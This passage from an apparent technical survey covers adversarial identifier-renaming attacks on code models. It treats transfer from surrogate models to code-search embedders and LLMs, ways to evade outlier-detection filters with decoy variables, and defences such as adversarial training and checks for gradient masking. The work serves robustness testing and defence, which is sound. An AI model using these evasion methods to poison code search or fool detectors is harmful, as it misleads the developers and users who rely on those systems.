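| Claude-2 | 59.6% | 23.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 53.3% |

The CodeLlama result rests on only 90 functions, and the model often produced long explanations instead of a name.

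These rates include programs that had failed to fool the surrogate. If every program that fooled GPT-4 had also fooled the surrogate, and the surrogate was fooled as often on the functions that GPT-4 had named correctly as on the rest, then about 47% of the programs that fooled the surrogate also fooled GPT-4.

However, the study reports no random edits for comparison, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with the optimization. The language models' answers were fairly unstable even without an attack. When Zhang and colleagues added instructions or examples to the prompt without changing the code, GPT-4 lost about 8% of its correct answers and Claude-2 lost 13% to 18%. Random changes to the code might well do similar damage, and this instability could then account for most of the 23% for Claude-2.

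The language models also received the code in the seq2seq model's format, without indentation and with names split into separate words, so the results may not carry over to ordinary source files. The results also cover inserted code as well as renaming.

In *A Small Leak Sinks All*, Li and Tang (2025) reported success rates of up to 64% on larger code models without using gradients or renaming. Their attack inserts harmless code and comments chosen with the help of smaller models. They found that the positions that mattered most often differed between models. If the same is true of identifiers, the variable chosen using the surrogate may be a poor choice for the target, so an attacker who can make a few queries should try more than one.

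### Transfer in code search

Wang and colleagues provided much stronger evidence of transfer in August 2026. They optimized identifiers on CodeT5+ or OASIS, then measured how much renaming raised the programs' similarity to the query on four models. Two of the four, the 7.1-billion-parameter Nomic-embed-code and the closed Voyage-code-3, were never used as surrogates. The table shows the average gain over 10,000 pairs of queries and Python programs from the CosQA dataset. The second column shows each model's average similarity gap between a right answer and an irrelevant program.

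| Tested on | Gap to close | Gain when optimized on CodeT5+ | Gain when optimized on OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 0.336 | 0.389 | 0.232 |
| OASIS | 0.214 | 0.182 | 0.137 |
| Nomic-embed-code | 0.398 | 0.393 | 0.284 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 0.336 | 0.271 | 0.190 |

Programs optimized on CodeT5+ closed 99% of the gap on Nomic-embed-code, a model more than 60 times larger, and 81% on Voyage-code-3. In every combination, similarity rose for at least 96% of the pairs. Transfer was weaker on 10,000 C++ pairs from another dataset, CLARC, where programs optimized on CodeT5+ closed 41% of the gap on Voyage-code-3.

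Gains on the surrogate also predicted fairly well which attacks would work best. On the Python data, the gain on CodeT5+ correlated with the gain on another model at 0.62 to 0.64. An attacker can therefore prepare many programs and choose the most promising ones to submit without querying the target first.

The attacker doesn't need to know the exact wording of a query either. Wang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each query three times, and about 41% of the tokens in the paraphrases were new. The average gain on Voyage-code-3 was 0.252 for the paraphrases and 0.271 for the original queries.

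The effect on search results again depends on the set-up. In the test with a separate pool for each query, Voyage-code-3 ranked the right program first for 20.6% of queries, down from 79.4%. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives a slightly larger drop.) In the stricter test with one shared pool, much less of the damage transferred to other models. The mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the right program's position, fell by 0.38 on CodeT5+ but by only 0.12 on OASIS and 0.14 on Nomic-embed-code.

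Wang and colleagues also tested two closed language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro. Each model had to choose the function in a set that matched a description. Replacing two of the wrong functions with versions optimized on CodeT5+ lowered average accuracy over five programming languages from 94.6% to 77.0% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 95.0% to 78.0% for Gemini-3.1-Pro.

### How much the surrogate's gradients contribute

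The part of Wang and colleagues' attack that matches the query's words would probably work on any search model. They also tested the attack with each part removed in turn, to measure how much that part contributes when the attack is transferred to another model.

| Version of the attack | Share of gap closed on CodeT5+ (surrogate) | Share of gap closed on Nomic-embed-code |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and query words | 116% | 99% |
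| Query words only | 92% | 89% |
| Gradient only | 92% | 57% |

Query words alone worked almost as well on the target model, Nomic-embed-code, as on the surrogate, but the gradient alone was more than a third less effective on the target. Adding the gradient to the query words closed another 24% of the gap on the surrogate but only 10% on the target. An attacker who used only query words would still get about nine tenths of the full gain on the target.

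The gradient made more difference on the two language models. Using query words alone lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 10.8 points, compared with 17.6 for the full attack. On Gemini-3.1-Pro, the drops were 11.0 and 17.0 points. The exact sizes should be treated with some caution, because the paper doesn't report their uncertainty and lists three programming languages for the dataset but gives results for five.

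Natural-looking names also mattered more on the language models than on the search models. Without the rule that preserves naming style, the attack was slightly stronger on Nomic-embed-code, but the drop in accuracy shrank to about 4 points on both language models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to incoherent names being less convincing to a language model. A tester who optimizes on a search model alone wouldn't see this difference.

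DAMP, which has no query-word term, also transferred in this setting. The programs it renamed using OASIS closed 49% of the gap on OASIS itself, 32% on CodeT5+, 41% on Nomic-embed-code and 38% on Voyage-code-3. So names chosen by gradient can transfer, despite the failure to find transfer in 2019.

As a black-box comparison, Wang and colleagues ran CodeAttack directly on Voyage-code-3. CodeAttack finds vulnerable tokens by querying the target repeatedly. Over 1,000 pairs, it raised the similarity by an average of 0.052 and made about 10.8 million calls, or 10,800 per pair. Programs optimized on CodeT5+ raised the similarity by 0.280 with one call each.

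This is a large practical advantage, but only part of it can come from gradients. CodeAttack was designed for classification, and Wang and colleagues adapted it for search. Measuring what the surrogate's gradients add would also require attacking Voyage-code-3 with the version that uses only query words. The results on Nomic-embed-code suggest that this version would easily beat CodeAttack.

### When a surrogate beats direct access

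Surprisingly, gradients from another model can produce a stronger attack than the target model's own. Programs optimized on CodeT5+ raised OASIS's similarity scores by 0.182, while programs optimized on OASIS itself raised them by 0.137. On the C++ data, the gains were 0.131 and 0.092.

OASIS may be harder to optimize against. It is a larger model, and its first-order estimates may be less accurate. Its tokenizer also attaches brackets and spaces to names, which restricts the available replacements. The settings may have favoured CodeT5+ too, because Wang and colleagues chose the weight on query words using CodeT5+ as the surrogate and checked the results on OASIS and Nomic-embed-code. An attacker without access to the target couldn't tune the weight that way, although the choice between the two best values made little difference.

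Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, likewise found that attacks with direct access to a language model were not always stronger than attacks that used a surrogate.

A tester who has the target's weights should therefore also try an attack built on a surrogate model. If that attack succeeds and the direct one fails, the target may be hard to optimize against without being robust.

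DAMP's direct attack on OASIS also did worse than transfer from CodeT5+, with an average gain of 0.105 compared with 0.187 on the same 1,000 pairs. It took longer, using 81 minutes of GPU time compared with 47. But these two attacks differ in their scoring rules as well as in the model that supplies the gradients, so it is fairer to compare the results of Wang and colleagues' own method on both models.

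### What the surrogate and the target must share

The surrogate's task needs an output that corresponds to the one the attacker wants to change. In code search, the query provides this link because every model receives the same words. The tasks don't have to be identical, since names optimized for a search model also misled language models that chose among functions. Chen and colleagues describe another link in CodeTAE, which attacks models fine-tuned from a shared pre-trained encoder. CodeTAE uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients and had success rates of 30% to 80%.

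Models trained on similar code can learn the same associations between names and tasks, so a name like `upperhexdigits` might lead more than one model to predict "escape". Wang and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data may explain their results, but too few of the models they tested have public details of their training data to check this. The experiment with GNN-FiLM and GGNN suggests that shared data isn't always enough. An attacker who knows the training data can also count names, as STRATA does, without training a surrogate.

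A shared tokenizer helps keep the target's input close to the one the attacker optimized, but attacks can transfer without it. They transferred from CodeT5+ to Voyage-code-3, although CodeT5+ has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and Voyage-code-3 has about 152,000. OASIS and Voyage-code-3 share a tokenizer, and their gains had a correlation of 0.88, the highest of any pair on the Python data. But programs optimized on CodeT5+ did more damage on Voyage-code-3 than those optimized on OASIS did. A surrogate with a different tokenizer can be the better choice if it is easier to attack.

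**Architecture.** Attacks don't always transfer between models with similar designs, as the two graph networks suggest, and they can transfer between models of very different sizes. But the search models are all designed to place code near matching queries, so successful transfer between them is weak evidence about transfer between, for example, a graph network and a transformer on VarMisuse.

None of these studies changes one factor at a time. A tester could do so by training a small surrogate and several variants of it, each with only its data, tokenizer, architecture or random starting weights changed. If names chosen on the first surrogate fail to transfer even to the variant with different starting weights, the attack depends on chance differences between training runs, and a surrogate that resembles the target more closely is unlikely to help.

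## Training and testing defences with gradient attacks

Developers have the weights of their own models, so they can compute the gradients that an outside attacker may have to do without. They can use these gradients to find programs that fool a model, then train the model on those programs. This is called adversarial training, and it requires new attacks on the training programs as the model changes.

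The attack therefore has to be quick. The black-box attack MHM needed hundreds of model runs per success on average, while one gradient step takes about as much computation as three forward passes. Yefet and colleagues found that adding such a step made the training of code2vec about three times slower. One would expect this if each program needs three forward and backward passes: one for ordinary training, one to find the new name and one to train on the renamed program. An untargeted attack uses the same loss as training, so the first two could share a pass, and training would then take closer to twice as long as usual.

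### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low after an attacker has done as much damage as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{q\in Q^k}J(\theta,q(x),y)\Big]$$

Here $Q^k$ is the set of all sequences of $k$ transformations, with new names and other details specified, and $q(x)$ is the program produced by applying one such sequence $q$ to $x$. The k-adversary solves the inner maximisation, and the developer solves the outer minimisation.

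*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* gives two reasons why solving the inner problem during training is too slow. There are too many sequences, and the transformations work on syntax trees while the models read tokens or tree paths. Every training step would have to call an outside program-analysis tool and convert the result. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore train with $k=1$ and prepare the program sketches beforehand. If $S_x$ is the set of sketches for program $x$, and $z[r]$ is the sketch $z$ with token $r$ in its hole, the objective becomes

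$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in S_x,\;r}J(\theta,z[r],y)\Big]$$

Applying eight transformations to 150,000 training programs produces up to 1.2 million sketches, but the tool makes each one only once. During training, the gradient step only chooses tokens.

Two further shortcuts weaken the attack. The training code chooses new tokens after each pass over the data for seq2seq and after every second pass for code2seq, so a model often trains on tokens that were the most damaging to an earlier version of it. The code also picks the transformation that does the most damage to a whole batch of programs, which may not be the worst one for each program. To preserve performance on ordinary programs, the final loss weights the original programs at 0.4 and the attacked ones at 0.6.

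### Defences for code2vec

Yefet and colleagues compared retraining with filters applied to a trained model's input. The simplest filter replaces every variable name with UNK, the marker for an unknown token. Renaming a variable then has no effect, but the model loses the information in the names.

Outlier detection tries to mask only the suspicious name. For each variable $z$, it measures the distance between the variable's embedding and $m_z$, the average embedding of all the other names and constants in the method:

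$$d(z)=\lVert e(z)-m_z\rVert$$

If the largest of these distances exceeds a threshold $\sigma$, the filter replaces that one variable with UNK. Otherwise it leaves the program unchanged. Yefet and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 2.7 after trying different values on validation data. A lower threshold masks more names, which makes the model more robust and less accurate.

They also tried two ways of training on attacked programs. Adversarial training adds the loss on the original program to the loss on a version renamed by one untargeted gradient step. Adversarial fine-tuning first trains the model normally, then makes one pass over the training set using only the attacked versions.

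| Defence | F1 without an attack | Robustness to untargeted renaming | Robustness to renaming that targets `run` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.00% | 51.52% |
| All names masked, no retraining | 79.98 | 100% | 100% |
| All names masked, with retraining | 90.40 | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier detection | 97.92 | 74.35% | 96.49% |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80% | 94.48% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.59% | 68.94% |

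(The paper's text gives 97.02 and 75.35% for outlier detection, but its table has the figures above.)

The F1 scores cover only methods that the original model labelled correctly, which is why the undefended model scores 100. This biases the comparison against the retrained models. If adversarial training made code2vec mislabel some of these methods but correctly label others that the original model got wrong, the table would show only the losses.

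Masking all the names fully protects a model against variable renaming, but not against other changes. The smoothed attack by Srikant and colleagues, for example, still worked on a model trained without variable names.

Across the ten target labels, outlier detection cut DAMP's average success rate from 38.5% to 9.7%, and adversarial training cut it to 7.2%. But outlier detection helped little when the target was `load`, raising robustness from 55.65% to 60.27%, while adversarial training raised it to 88.29%.

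Fine-tuning did badly by every measure. It even lowered robustness to an inserted variable that targets `run`, from 77.63% to 56.64%. Training for a single pass on only attacked programs evidently damaged what the model had learned without teaching it to resist new names. Shrinking the vocabulary didn't help either. With 10,000 tokens, robustness to untargeted renaming was 6.56% and F1 fell to 92.66.

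### Training on one change and testing on five

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared gradient-based adversarial training with two methods that need less computation. Data augmentation adds one randomly transformed copy of each program to the training data. Random adversarial training searches for the most damaging kind of transformation, as the full method does, but uses a random token instead of choosing one by gradient. The table gives F1 averaged over four Java and Python datasets, calculated from the paper's results. Both attacks in the table choose tokens by gradient and may insert code as well as rename.

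| Model | Training | No attack | One transformation | Five transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Ordinary | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.1 |
| seq2seq | Data augmentation | 33.7 | 23.5 | 18.2 |
| seq2seq | Adversarial, random tokens | 39.1 | 30.2 | 25.1 |
| seq2seq | Adversarial, gradient tokens | 39.1 | 33.5 | 29.7 |
| code2seq | Ordinary | 39.4 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| code2seq | Data augmentation | 39.6 | 22.1 | 15.0 |
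| code2seq | Adversarial, random tokens | 40.0 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| code2seq | Adversarial, gradient tokens | 40.4 | 28.1 | 23.8 |

Training against one transformation clearly helped against attacks that used five. Under five transformations, the ordinary seq2seq model kept 36% of its F1 and the adversarially trained one kept 76%. The ordinary code2seq model kept 39% and the adversarially trained one 59%. On one Java dataset, five transformations lowered the ordinary seq2seq model's F1 from 32.3 to 9.8, and the adversarially trained model's from 37.8 to 29.7. A developer can therefore save computation by not searching through long sequences of transformations during training.

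The gradient accounts for only part of the benefit. Against one transformation, training with random tokens gave about three quarters of the full improvement on seq2seq and half of it on code2seq. A developer without time for gradient attacks could therefore get considerable protection from random tokens, as long as training still searches for the most damaging kind of transformation. Augmentation, which skips that search, had no effect on code2seq.

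Adversarial training raised seq2seq's F1 on unmodified inputs by almost six points, although it usually lowers performance on them somewhat. Part of the model's higher score under attack therefore comes from this general improvement. This doesn't affect the gain from choosing tokens by gradient rather than at random, because the models trained in these two ways had the same average F1 before the attack.

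### Training on a stronger attack

*Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* tests whether training a model against a stronger attack defends it better. Srikant and colleagues trained one seq2seq model against the random-site attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, and another against their own alternating optimization with smoothing. They then ran three attacks on each model. The table shows the share of originally correct output tokens that each attack changed by altering one site in each Python program.

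| Training | Random site | Alternating | Alternating, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.87% | 23.16% | 30.25% |
| Against the random-site attack | 17.99% | 18.87% | 19.11% |
| Against alternating with smoothing | 12.73% | 13.01% | 13.75% |

Training against the stronger attack produced the more robust model, even when the test used the weaker attack. But one round of smoothed alternation takes up to 20 gradient computations, while the random-site attack takes one. Training against the simpler search described earlier, which tries the gradient step at every site, would show whether the optimization is worth the extra computation.

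The table has no figures for performance on unmodified programs. Since the success rate counts only tokens that the model predicted correctly before the attack, a model could become more robust by this measure while getting fewer names right.

### Adversarial training without gradients

In 2020, Bielik and Vechev trained type-prediction models against randomly sampled changes and found much smaller benefits. Robustness rose from 44.9% to 51.9% on an LSTM, but by only 0.2 points on one of their graph networks. They say the gains were small because these models read files of up to hundreds of lines, where any change can affect every prediction.

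The test was also much harder than the training, because the models trained on only 20 sampled changes per example, but a prediction counted as robust only if it survived all 1,300 attempts. When Bielik and Vechev also removed irrelevant edges from the program graph and trained a series of models that could decline to answer, a GGNN reached 67.0% robustness, compared with 57.9% from adversarial training alone. Its accuracy was 87.7%, one point higher than after ordinary training.

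More recently, in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of code. Their attack also works without gradients. It uses a genetic algorithm to combine new identifier names, suggested by the language model CodeT5, with structural changes such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. They attacked 10% of the training set, then fine-tuned the detector for one pass on a mixture of 70% original and 30% attacked programs.

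The detector's accuracy rose from 32.5% to 94.4% on attacked Java programs and from 26.0% to 96.9% on attacked Python programs, and hardly changed on unmodified programs. Yin and colleagues argue that black-box attacks are more applicable in practice because they need only the model's inputs and outputs. That is a good reason for an outsider to use them, but developers can compute gradients for their own detector. A better reason for using black-box attacks is that there is no gradient to follow when swapping one kind of loop for another.

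These results look far better than the 13.59% that Yefet and colleagues got from fine-tuning. Mixing in original programs may well have helped, but the tests also differ. Yin and colleagues ran both versions of the detector on the same set of attacked programs, so the attack can't have been tailored to each. The original detector did much worse than chance on that set, which suggests the attack was aimed at it. In that case, the 94.4% and 96.9% mostly measure whether old adversarial programs still work on the new detector. An attacker would run a new search against the new detector, and the detector's accuracy could then be much lower.

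### An attacker who knows about the filter

The outlier-detection result has a similar weakness. Yefet and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model but not the filter, so DAMP didn't take the filter into account when choosing names. The filter may have been especially good at catching those names, because the first-order estimate favours long embeddings, which are likely to be far from the average of the other names.

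An attacker who knows the filter can simply exclude the names it would catch:

$$\max_t\,(e(t)-e(s))\cdot g\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert e(t)-m\rVert\le\sigma$$

where $m$ is the average embedding of the method's other names and constants. This takes one extra distance calculation per candidate.

In the earlier worked example, `a` had the embedding $(0.6,-0.1)$ and an estimate of 0.5, while `b` had $(2.0,1.5)$ and an estimate of 1.1. Suppose the other names average $(0.3,0.2)$ and the threshold is 1. The filter would mask `b`, which is 2.14 from the average, but not `a`, which is 0.42 away. The informed attacker can therefore still use `a`, with about half the estimated damage of `b`.

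The result for `load` suggests that such names are often available. DAMP succeeded on about 40% of programs for that label with the filter in place, although it did not search for names that would pass it.

The filter also masks only one variable. An attacker who can both rename a variable and insert an unused one could give the unused variable a name with a very distant embedding. The filter would mask this decoy and leave the misleading name alone. A developer could respond by masking every variable beyond the threshold, but the attacker could then go back to choosing names within the threshold.

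A proper test of the defence would treat the filter and the model as one system. The attack should discard names that the filter would catch, then run the shortlist through both parts. Repeating this at several thresholds would show how much F1 drops for each gain in robustness. Until someone does this, the 68.80% for adversarial training is more convincing than the 74.35% for outlier detection, because adversarial training puts the protection in the weights, which the attack can use.

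### When a defence only spoils the gradients

A defence can also leave the model vulnerable to harmful names but make the gradient a poor guide to finding them, much as in the manipulated sentiment classifiers described earlier. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A trivial change can cause this. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a model's output scores by 100 before turning them into probabilities. The highest score stays the highest, so the model makes the same predictions and the same names fool it. But if the right label used to lead by 4, it now leads by 400. The other labels' probabilities are around $e^{-400}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The loss on the right label and its gradient are then exactly zero, so every name gets the same first-order estimate. An untargeted DAMP attack would have no basis for choosing between names, while random names would work as well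 as before. A targeted attack would still have a usable gradient, because the loss on the target label is large.

Adversarial training can cause a less obvious version of the problem. The training attacks on code2vec, seq2seq and code2seq mostly took a single gradient step, so training penalised only mistakes on the names that this step found. A model can reduce these mistakes either by becoming more robust to misleading names in general or by changing its gradients so that the step finds harmless names.

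The usual warning sign is a black-box attack that beats the gradient attack on the defended model. Yefet and colleagues tested their defences only with DAMP, which changed 31.20% of predictions after adversarial training. Before that training, random names changed 65.90%. If random names still changed more than 31.20% after it, the defence would be weaker than the DAMP result suggests. Testing random names would take only a few forward passes per program.

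Ramakrishnan and colleagues also ran random attacks on their adversarially trained models. On the ordinary seq2seq models, gradient-chosen tokens lowered F1 by an average of 6.3 points more than random tokens did. After adversarial training, the difference was 1.7 points. On code2seq, the difference shrank from 5.4 points to 2.4. The gradient attack still did more damage, so there is no sign that the gradients failed completely. But the random attack tried only one token for each sketch, and with equal computation it might have done more damage than the gradient attack on the adversarially trained models.

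The results from Srikant and colleagues raise the same question. Training against the random-site attack lowered that attack's success rate by less than two points, but lowered the smoothed attack's by eleven. Oddly, the training protected best against an attack it didn't use. The model may have lost the weaknesses that only a careful search could find, or its gradients may no longer guide the search. All three test attacks use gradients, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

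The black-box attack MHM beat the gradient attack CARROT on some undefended models because CARROT got stuck, so a black-box win against a defended model doesn't prove that the defence has made the gradients less useful. The tester should therefore run both attacks before and after adding the defence, with equal computation. If the gradient attack was ahead before and falls behind afterwards, the defence has probably made the gradients less useful.

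Developers can also use the undefended model for the surrogate check described earlier, and test more names per gradient to see whether the first search missed any weaknesses.

The final robustness figure should count a program as robust only if no attack on it fools the model. If DAMP fools the model on 300 of 1,000 programs and a random search fools it on 250, with 150 in common, the two attacks together fool it on 400. The model's robustness is then at most 60%, whereas testing with DAMP alone would give 70%.
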